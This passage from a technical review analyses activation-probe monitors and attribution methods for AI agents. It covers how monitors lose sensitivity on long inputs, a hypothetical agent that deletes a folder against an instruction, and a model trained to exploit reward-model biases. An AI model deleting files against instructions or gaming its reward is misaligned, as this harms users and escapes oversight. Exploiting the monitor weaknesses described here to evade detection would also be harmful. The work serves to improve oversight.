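| 1 token, $8\sigma$ above normal | 0.03 | 8 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| 50 tokens, $2\sigma$ above normal | 0.3 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| 10,000 tokens, $0.1\sigma$ above normal | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Threshold | 2.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Each event stands out clearly only when the window is about as long as the event. The mean would detect the longest event about 80% of the time.

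Real scores are correlated, so the maximum gives fewer false alarms than it would with independent scores, but the rolling mean removes less noise. If false alarms come in bursts of 20 tokens while their overall rate stays at 1 in 100,000, an input of 100,000 tokens contains 0.05 bursts on average. The maximum then gives a false alarm on 5% of inputs, compared with 63% if the scores were independent. But a burst fills 40% of a 50-token window, so averaging reduces it much less than it would an isolated false alarm. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.9, which fades geometrically with distance, a 50-token average reduces the noise by a factor of only 1.8. If a harmless document scores high throughout because of its subject, the rolling mean will also be high, whatever the window length.

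### Results on short texts

The rolling-mean rule for probes comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The training texts were synthetic, and the six test sets came from other sources. The attention-weighted, softmax and mean rules did best, and the last-token rule did consistently badly. The maximum and the rolling mean, which used a 40-token window, came close to the best rules only on one medical dataset. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model used as a classifier caught 55%.

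McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. The texts were also short, averaging about 300 tokens according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the datasets. A 50-token passage would be a sixth of such a text, so taking the mean would dilute its scores much less than in a long input.

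Other work on short texts also finds fairly small differences. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for combining activations on 17 concepts, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, which first averages within chunks, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger, between 0.04 and 0.11, for concepts of intermediate difficulty. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

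A rule for combining scores can also do badly because the probe wasn't trained for it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) computed directions from last-token activations, then used them to score every token and took the maximum score. This lowered the AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The paper concludes that the directions did not transfer to other tokens, but it did not test directions computed from all positions. A direction's meaning may also change over a long conversation.

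### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, reports the most direct test on long inputs. The probes read activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were trained on 3,175 examples, none long. The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of public code. In the harmful inputs, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last code repository.

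Besides the standard rules, the researchers tried three that take a maximum:

- The moving-average rule updates a running average at each token, giving the new score a weight of one half, and keeps the highest value.
- MultiMax computes several different scores per token, takes the maximum of each over the whole input, and adds up the maxima.
- Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and keeps the highest.

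| Probe | Harmless short inputs flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 scores per token | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
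| Attention-weighted, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The mean and the attention-weighted rule work on short inputs but miss nearly everything on long ones. The attention-weighted probe fails on long inputs because of dilution, as the paper correctly says when it explains MultiMax. Elsewhere the paper says that this probe "overtriggers" on long contexts, but the probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs.

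Learned weights can become diluted in long inputs because they must add up to one. Suppose each token of a 50-token request gets 19 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request then has half the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1% in one of 900,000. To keep half, each of its tokens would need 18,000 times the ordinary weight, and training on short texts doesn't require the probe to learn such a large ratio. Training on long inputs solved the problem, but it was much more expensive.

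As the calculation above predicts, the probes that take a maximum gave more false alarms on longer inputs, but the size of the increase varied widely. For MultiMax with 20 scores per token, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 82%, which would be expected if a long input were equivalent to about 150 independent short ones. The equivalent number is 27 for ordinary MultiMax and about two for rolling attention. For comparison, a long input could hold 900 texts of 1,000 tokens.

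The 10-token window explains only part of rolling attention's advantage. When the researchers trained a probe with rolling attention but used the MultiMax rule at test time, it flagged 1.8% of the harmless long inputs and missed 1.7% of the long attacks. With the window at test time, the figures were 1.2% and 3.0%. This trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks is expected, but it is small and based on few errors. The reported percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean four misses with MultiMax and seven with the window. Training with the window seems to have mattered more than using it at test time.

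The researchers chose every threshold on short inputs. A higher threshold for long inputs would reduce MultiMax's false alarms and presumably miss more attacks, so the table cannot show which rule ranks long inputs best. It also has no results for lengths between the short inputs and the near-million-token ones, so we don't know at what length the mean begins to fail.

Each of the long attacks contained a brief request, which suits a window of 10 tokens. In a separate test on conversations where the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, rolling attention missed 26% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations. Such attacks may need longer windows, but the training data included only 41 of them, which could also explain the errors.

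### Requiring evidence in several windows

He and colleagues wanted to detect conversations about biological and chemical weapons without flagging harmless scientific ones that use the same terms. These conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens. To keep one brief peak from deciding the verdict, their method averages the scores in every 16-token window and then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. An earlier study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had found that detection improved with window length up to about 16 tokens and declined with more smoothing.

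With a penalty for uneven scores on harmless conversations, the method caught 36% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes when 1% of the harmless ones were wrongly flagged. On the chemical data, the method without the penalty beat a softmax-weighted rule over the same windows by 2.1 points with Qwen3, measured by a version of the AUROC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates. The gain with Llama 3.1 was 2.0 points, which is within the variation between training runs. On the short texts from McKenzie and colleagues, the method did slightly worse than the best existing rule.

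However, the formula allows the eight windows to overlap. A single very high score raises all 16 windows that contain it, so one token can produce all eight of the highest-scoring windows. The gain may therefore come from how the rule shapes training rather than from independent evidence in several places. Repeating the test with windows that don't overlap would settle this.

He and colleagues also report that performance still declines in long, harmless conversations full of technical terms. Scores in these conversations stay high over many windows, so averaging over a longer span or requiring several high-scoring windows cannot distinguish them from conversations with a lasting harmful purpose.

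### Using the whole curve of scores

A monitor can also treat the token scores as a curve and use its shape. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* for seven models that write out their reasoning before answering. The probes read the prompt and the reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be harmful.

Scores from single tokens varied too much to give a usable curve, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. A token's score depends on what the activation there represents, which may be a comma or the start of a new sentence. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 0.72 for the last token, 0.91 for average pooling and 0.93 for maximum pooling.

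A running average of all the token scores so far is smooth, but it responds less to each new score as the input grows. At token 10,000, a new score moves the average by only a ten-thousandth of the difference between them. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used a cumulative maximum instead. Their probe turns each activation into several hundred numbers, keeps the highest value each has reached so far, and adds these maxima using positive and negative weights. The combined score can therefore fall even though no maximum ever decreases. For example, suppose the maximum of a number that counts toward harm, with weight 1, rises from 0 to 3 at token 100, and the maximum of one that counts against it, with weight −1, rises from 0 to 2 at token 400. The combined score rises to 3 and later falls to 1.

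A second classifier, a random forest, made the prediction from dozens of features of this curve. Trend features include the slope over the whole reasoning and over its last third. Dwell times measure the share of tokens scoring above 0.7 and the longest unbroken run above 0.7 or 0.9. Peak features count rises that stand out from their surroundings by at least 0.05.

The original probe had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 tested combinations of model, training data and test data. In those 34, the features raised AUROC by an average of 0.22. They added little where the probe was already accurate.

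Some of this gain may be unrelated to timing. The original probe learned from labels in existing datasets, while the second classifier learned from what each model actually did. The second classifier could also correct a probe that ranked answers backwards. On one dataset, the probe for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had an AUROC of 0.31, and the features raised it to 0.80. Reversing the probe's scores would have given 0.69. A fairer baseline would train the second classifier on the final score alone. For harmfulness, the most useful features described where the curve ended, and two groups of features were enough for the best performance.

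Dwell times on this curve are also a poor measure of how long a state lasts, because the pooling rule can lengthen them. If one of the probe's internal numbers spikes for a single token, that spike stays in the maximum for the rest of the text, so the score can remain high long after the activation has returned to normal.

Predictions of wrong answers in mathematics relied more on how much the curve fluctuated. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues held out one category of problems at a time, the features improved the AUROC by an average of 0.06. The first 5% of the reasoning was almost enough to predict wrong answers, while predictions of harmfulness improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. Measured in tokens, however, predictions of harmfulness leveled off after about 1,000, while predictions of wrong answers were still improving at 4,000. The mathematical texts vary sixfold in length,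 so the first 5% can end at quite different token positions.

### Several windows at once

These limits apply to a single fixed window, but a monitor can apply windows of several lengths to the same stored scores. In the example with Gaussian noise, a monitor that uses windows of 1, 50 and 10,000 tokens would catch all three events. To keep false alarms at 1% of inputs, it would have to raise the threshold from 5.2 to 5.4. With 17 windows, doubling in length from 1 token to 65,536, the threshold would be 5.7. If the monitor kept the threshold at 5.2, false alarms could rise to 3% of inputs with three windows and 17% with 17 windows.

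The penalty is likely to be larger with real scores, because their extremes don't follow a Gaussian curve and some harmless documents score differently from others across their whole length. The thresholds then have to be estimated from data. Rolling attention's 1.2% false-alarm rate on long inputs is based on 10 false alarms in 812 inputs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.3%. If 17 windows split a total false-alarm rate of 1% evenly, each can raise a false alarm on only 0.06% of harmless inputs. Observing 10 false alarms per window would then take about 17,000 harmless inputs, or 15 billion tokens if the inputs were as long as those in the Gemini tests.

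Few experiments have used several windows, and the benefit of doing so is unclear. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a small network that applies three window widths to the curve, but it did no better than their hand-made features. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a hallucination detector, learns a weight for each of several averaging lengths at each position, although its positions appear to be layers rather than tokens.

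The rolling windows in the Gemini, high-stakes and weapons studies cover 10 to 40 tokens. In the invented run, a carelessness probe with such a window would respond to the single most careless step, so it could not distinguish one careless command from a slide that lasts 35,000 tokens. A window about as long as the slide could, but only if the researchers had enough long runs without a slide to learn how much the average normally varies.

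## Causal attribution to tokens, sentences and agent steps

A monitor may find the careless stretch in the invented run, but that stretch may not have caused the deletion. The agent might have deleted the folder even after 35,000 careful tokens, because of the false backup report alone. To test a possible cause, a researcher removes it and checks whether the agent still deletes the folder. The researcher can remove a token, a sentence, an agent step or a longer stretch at once, and this choice can change which cause the test identifies.

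### When either of two passages is enough

Suppose again that the agent has copied the backup report into its notes at token 70,000, and that either the report or the copy is enough to make it delete the folder. Let $f$ be 1 if the agent deletes the folder and 0 if it doesn't.

| Passages left in the context | $f$ |
|---|---|
| Report and note | 1 |
| Report only | 1 |
| Note only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

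The two separate effects add up to 0, while the joint effect of removing both passages is 1. The gap comes from the interaction between the passages,

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{report}) - f(\text{note}) + f(\text{neither}) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1,$$

because the joint effect always equals the sum of the separate effects minus $I$. If the agent needed both passages, $I$ would be $+1$.

The table assumes that the later text stays fixed. If the researcher removed the report and let the agent continue from token 50,000, the agent would never write the note, so removing the report alone would prevent the deletion. An experiment that keeps the later text fixed measures only the direct effect of a passage, while one that regenerates the text also includes the passage's effect through what the agent writes afterward.

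Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the joint effect into shares that always add up to the total. Computing them means adding the passages in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Whichever passage comes first, the report or the note, contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets one half. Each would also get one half if the agent needed both, so the shares don't show whether the passages are interchangeable or jointly necessary.

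The shares also depend on how the researcher divides the text. Suppose the note has two sentences and works only if both are present. With three parts, there are six possible orders. The report changes the outcome in four of them, and each sentence does so in one. The report's share rises to two thirds and the note's total falls to one third, although the agent and the text are the same. A note of ten sentences, all of them necessary, would get only 1/11. If any one of the ten were enough, the note would get 10/11. Adding up fine-grained scores therefore doesn't give the score of the longer passage, even with a method whose scores always sum to the total effect.

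Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of parts. For 50 agent steps, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

### Explaining a single output

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain why a model produced a particular token. They train a network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using sparse features much like those of an SAE. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the transcoder's errors. Each edge gives one node's contribution to another.

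*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas and from there to the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

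The method has to freeze the attention weights at their values for that prompt so that the contributions add up. A graph therefore shows what content moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show that the model found the name by attending to the token that had followed "Aunt" earlier. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless". It probably matters more in long contexts, where the model can attend to many more tokens. An explanation of the deletion should include why the model acted on the backup report and not on the instruction at token 400.

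Graphs also grow quickly with prompt length. With about 100 active features per token, a 30-token prompt has 3,000 features and 4.5 million feature pairs, consistent with the researchers' remark that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. The invented run would have 10 million features and 50 trillion pairs. The researchers' standard pruning keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behavior, which would still leave a million nodes. Heavier pruning might work, since most of a long text may be irrelevant to any one output, but finding the irrelevant parts also requires attribution.

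Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Still, a graph for a single token can reveal a lasting condition. The researchers studied a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogs they tried, but in only one of the same texts when the dialog format was removed. Inhibiting this feature and related ones lowered the probability of an unrequested rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The graph could show this condition because the model represented it at that token.

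A lasting influence can also leave a trace at a single token. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activated features for "rabbit" at the line break, before writing a second line that ended in that word. Steering those features changed the ending only when researchers steered them at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A search for features that stay active through the whole line would have missed this plan.

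Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the input tokens directly, without a replacement network. Token $i$ gets the score

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i).$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention paths that lead to the output, and $K_i$ measures how much the model's prediction changes when the token is masked. $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes, and is meant to detect tokens whose gradient is near zero even though a larger change to them would affect the output.

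Masking one token at a time fails in the example with two sufficient passages, because the other passage still supports the prediction. Curvature could help in principle, since the full matrix of second derivatives includes interactions between tokens. But the formula Pramanik and colleagues give for estimating $S_i$ varies only the token being scored and uses only that token's part of the result, so it omits these interactions. They also derive that the scores add up to the total effect only when interactions between tokens are small.

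The method is slow on long inputs. With 2,048 tokens, the full version took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples. Splitting the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens reduced this to 690 seconds. Faithfulness, measured by removing tokens in order of their scores and recording how far the model's confidence drops, fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Also using a less compute-intensive approximation of the curvature reduced the time to 580 seconds, with a faithfulness of 0.55.

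A loss of 0.04 seems small, but its size depends on how much of the relevant evidence was far away. Tokens more than 512 positions apart never share a window, and Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windows can miss interactions between them. The stories they print as examples are only five sentences long. If the test inputs were similar stories surrounded by other text, the windows would have missed few relevant interactions. In the invented run, a 512-token window that contains the deletion would contain neither the instruction nor the backup report.

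### Sentences in a line of reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its last tokens depend mostly on text it wrote itself. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines which sentences of the reasoning determined the final answer. The study used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

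A simple test of a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model after each sentence, make it answer immediately, and see how the answers shift. Calculations shifted the answers most. But an earlier decision may have made a calculation inevitable, and the test doesn't detect that decision's effect if the model can't yet answer at that point.

For each sentence $S$, the main method generates 100 continuations that keep $S$ and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some other sentence $T$ and everything after. It then compares the final answers from the two sets.

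Often $T$ is only a paraphrase of $S$. Suppose the model plans to convert a number to decimal, and 90 of the 100 new continuations begin with the same plan in other words. The two sets of answers would then be similar even if everything depended on the plan. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations in which $T$ differs in meaning, which they judged by a numerical measure of similarity between sentences. The importance of $S$ is the divergence between the two distributions of answers:

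$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\big)$$

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied the five digits by four binary digits each and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Suppose a sentence proposing to check the count another way raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 60%, and all the other answers are 20. Its importance is then $0.3\ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.18$. A sentence that doesn't change the share of each answer has an importance of zero.

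Sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack, scored higher than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that these high-level sentences steer the reasoning.

A low score means that the model could do without that particular sentence, but it may still use the sentence's content. If researchers remove a calculation, the model will often perform it a few sentences later and reach the same answer. This is another case of the problem of two sufficient passages, except that the second passage appears only after the first is removed. The filter also leaves little data for predictable sentences. When 95 of 100 replacements are paraphrases, the filter leaves only five continuations for the estimate.

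Two other methods partly agree with the resampling. Certain attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and planning and uncertainty sentences were among those they attended to most. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. Across pairs of sentences, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. But with correlations this low, the two methods will often identify different sentences as the cause of the same later step.

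Resampling takes a lot of compute. With 100 continuations per sentence, each averaging half the length of the solution, resampling one solution generates about 30 million tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the length, so the invented run would take about 17 billion. Every continuation would also need its own copy of the shared drive, because the agent changes the files as it works.

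Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, avoid regeneration. Their method, CAGE, keeps the original text and chains direct scores together. It can use any existing attribution method to score how much each piece of text contributed to each later piece that the model generated. To save computation, the researchers treat sentences as the pieces. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the scores leading into each generated sentence sum to one. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct scores, the total influence along all chains is

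$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix.

Suppose the agent's decision to delete is influenced 60% by its own note, 30% by a list of folders and 10% by the backup report, and the note itself is influenced 80% by the report and 20% by the list. A method that counts only direct influence ranks the list above the report. Adding the influence that passes through the note reverses the ranking, with a total of $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$ for the report and $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$ for the list. In tests on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, including such indirect influence improved the scores of existing methods by up to 40% on average.

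Setting negative scores to zero would discard important information in the invented run. The instruction to delete nothing without asking should make the deletion less likely, so an accurate direct score for it would be negative. CAGE would change that score to zero, as if the instruction had played no part. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because negative values make the sums along chains unstable. Rescaling also discards information, because the shares always sum to one, even when the model would have written the same sentence whatever the context contained.

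Small errors also multiply along a chain. If a method overestimates each of 20 links by 10%, it overestimates the influence along the whole chain by a factor of 6.7. Rescaling limits the total influence but not the errors in how it is divided.

### Tracing a claim through an agent's turns

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies the same idea to conversations between agents, users and tools. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim goes back to the agent's earlier judgment that the customer was eligible, which combined a health reason the customer had given with an insurance entry in a tool result. A single pass of attribution instead gives the highest score to a tool message that confirms the cancellation and contains no information about insurance.

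Their method scores all turns before the claim and follows the strongest ones, up to three. If one of these is a user message or the system prompt, the trace ends there. If it is a tool result, the trace moves to the agent's call to that tool. If it is the agent's own text, the method scores everything before that turn in the same way, and so on for up to eight links. Finally, it drops weak links.

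To test this, the researchers built a benchmark from recorded conversations. The harder part, TauBench, has airline and retail tasks that average 27 turns and about 7,000 tokens. The table gives averages over four small open models. The first two result columns show the percentage of original sources found, and the last two show F1 scores for the links between turns, which penalize missing and extra links.

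| Basis of the scores | Sources, single pass | Sources, traced back | Links, single pass | Links, traced back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 15 | 87 | 19 | 53 |
| Attention with learned weights (AT2) | 20 | 86 | 18 | 55 |
| Attention on random subsets (AttnTrace) | 28 | 65 | 12 | 21 |
| Removal of random sentences (ContextCite) | 24 | 78 | 17 | 49 |
| Similarity of wording | 40 | 77 | 10 | 15 |

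Tracing back helps every method, but the last row limits what we can conclude about causes. The method in that row compares only the text of the turns and uses nothing from inside a model, yet it finds 77% of the sources. The reference answers also came from language models that annotated the transcripts, and Tang and colleagues note that matching these answers doesn't mean identifying the model's internal causes. GPT-4.1 had produced the TauBench conversations, so the attention scores came from smaller models reading another model's text. Tracing back still improved the results when two of the smaller models regenerated the agent's turns themselves.

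The method therefore traces where information came from, which helps in checking a claim, but the agent may have had other reasons for what it did. The benchmark also favors specific facts, such as an ID, a date or an amount, that clearly come from an earlier turn. When an agent's work gradually becomes careless, the change has no such origin, and a method that follows three turns at a time could represent it only as a few arbitrary examples.

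Single-pass attention might miss early sources because they are many turns back or because the information passed through other turns on the way. Tang and colleagues argue that the number of links matters more than distance in turns, but their evidence includes a group they call too small to interpret: sources at least four links but at most four turns back. Without that group, the two effects look about equal. On TauBench, a single pass found 59% of sources that were one link and at most four turns away. It found 21% when there were two or three links over the same distance, and 19% when there was one link but the source was at least ten turns away. Tracing back largely removes both problems. It found over 90% of sources ten or more turns away, however many links were involved.

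The best unit for scoring depends on the method. In tests on 122 claims with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring sentences instead of words raised average attention's F1 score for links by 16 points on the easier conversations and 13 on TauBench. With AttnTrace, words did better, by 7 points for links and 28 for sources on TauBench.

Attention often peaks on punctuation, and the method scores a turn by its highest-scoring unit. Suppose a comma in an irrelevant sentence gets a weight of 0.05, the sentence's other 19 tokens get 0.004 each, and the 20 tokens of the relevant sentence get 0.008 each. The comma scores highest if the units are single words, but if they are sentences, scored by summing their token weights, the relevant sentence scores higher (0.16 against 0.126). AttnTrace repeats its calculation on random subsets of the context, so smaller units let it test the content in finer pieces, but the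 calculation takes much longer. With so few claims and only one model, the size of these differences is uncertain.

Using whole turns as nodes limits precision in another way. When the trace reaches one of the agent's turns, it continues to the sources of everything in that turn. If the agent's note at token 70,000 also listed folders and next steps, the trace would follow their origins too, although only the sentence about the backup mattered. Tang and colleagues leave tracing by sentence to future work, partly because it would produce many more nodes and links.

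### Explaining a whole run

Chaduvula and colleagues found that attribution did not reliably identify the fault in individual agent runs, so they argue that explanations should describe the whole trajectory instead. However, they never scored the tokens or steps of an agent's run, so their study is less direct evidence against token attribution than their conclusion suggests.

In the simple task, a classifier decided from word counts whether a job advertisement was for an IT position. When the researchers slightly changed the input, the ranking of the most important words stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for a small neural network on the same task. For the agents, GPT-5 read the record of each run and gave six yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether the agent had chosen suitable tools or lost track of the state of the task. The researchers trained a second classifier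 to predict success from these verdicts and computed attribution scores for the verdicts.

Those scores could not have located a fault, because the attribution was based on six verdicts about the whole run, which contained no information about position. The stability result is not evidence that the scores located one, since a method can give stable scores and still miss the cause.

In 50 airline tasks, the verdicts suggest that the main problem was losing track of the state. GPT-5 found this error in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the study elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for a single kind of error, and perhaps 15% of the time for at least one of six kinds. On a second benchmark, with web tasks, the error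 was slightly less common in failed runs than in successful ones, but only two runs succeeded. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones, so a real error in a failed run may not be why it failed.

The case for explaining agents at the level of the trajectory doesn't depend on this study. How well an agent did its task depends on the whole run, and some causes exist only over many steps. A list of the most influential tokens before the deletion could be accurate but omit that the agent had stopped opening files. A description of the run would include this, in terms that someone responsible for the agent could act on.

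But a description can fit the record and still be wrong about the cause. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts mainly support conclusions about correlation. If a judge blames an error at step 31, a researcher can correct that error and let the agent continue from there, repeating this several times. If the agent then succeeds much more often, the error contributed to the failure. If it doesn't, the judge may have been wrong, or a second error may have been enough to cause the failure on its own. The researcher can test for this by correcting both errors.

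When an agent's work gradually becomes careless, a researcher could replace a quarter, half or all of the careless steps with careful ones and rerun the ending. If deletions fell gradually as more steps were replaced, that would suggest the effect accumulates. A sudden fall would point to particular steps, which the researcher could then test sentence by sentence or token by token.

Detecting the effect of a single step in the slide takes far more reruns than detecting the effect of the whole slide. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 80% of reruns with the slide in place and in 40% without it. About 20 reruns of each version are enough to detect the difference reliably. If the slide consists of 40 steps that each contribute one percentage point, detecting the effect of one step would take about 25,000 reruns of each version, and testing all 40 would take about a million. In general,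 when an effect is divided evenly among $m$ steps, detecting one step's share takes roughly $m^2$ times as many reruns as detecting the whole effect.

A researcher can avoid this sampling noise by keeping the later text fixed and reading the probability of the delete command directly from the model. That takes one pass per step instead of thousands of reruns, but it measures only the direct effect. If an early careless step mattered because it led to later careless steps, those later steps are still in the text and would hide most of its influence.
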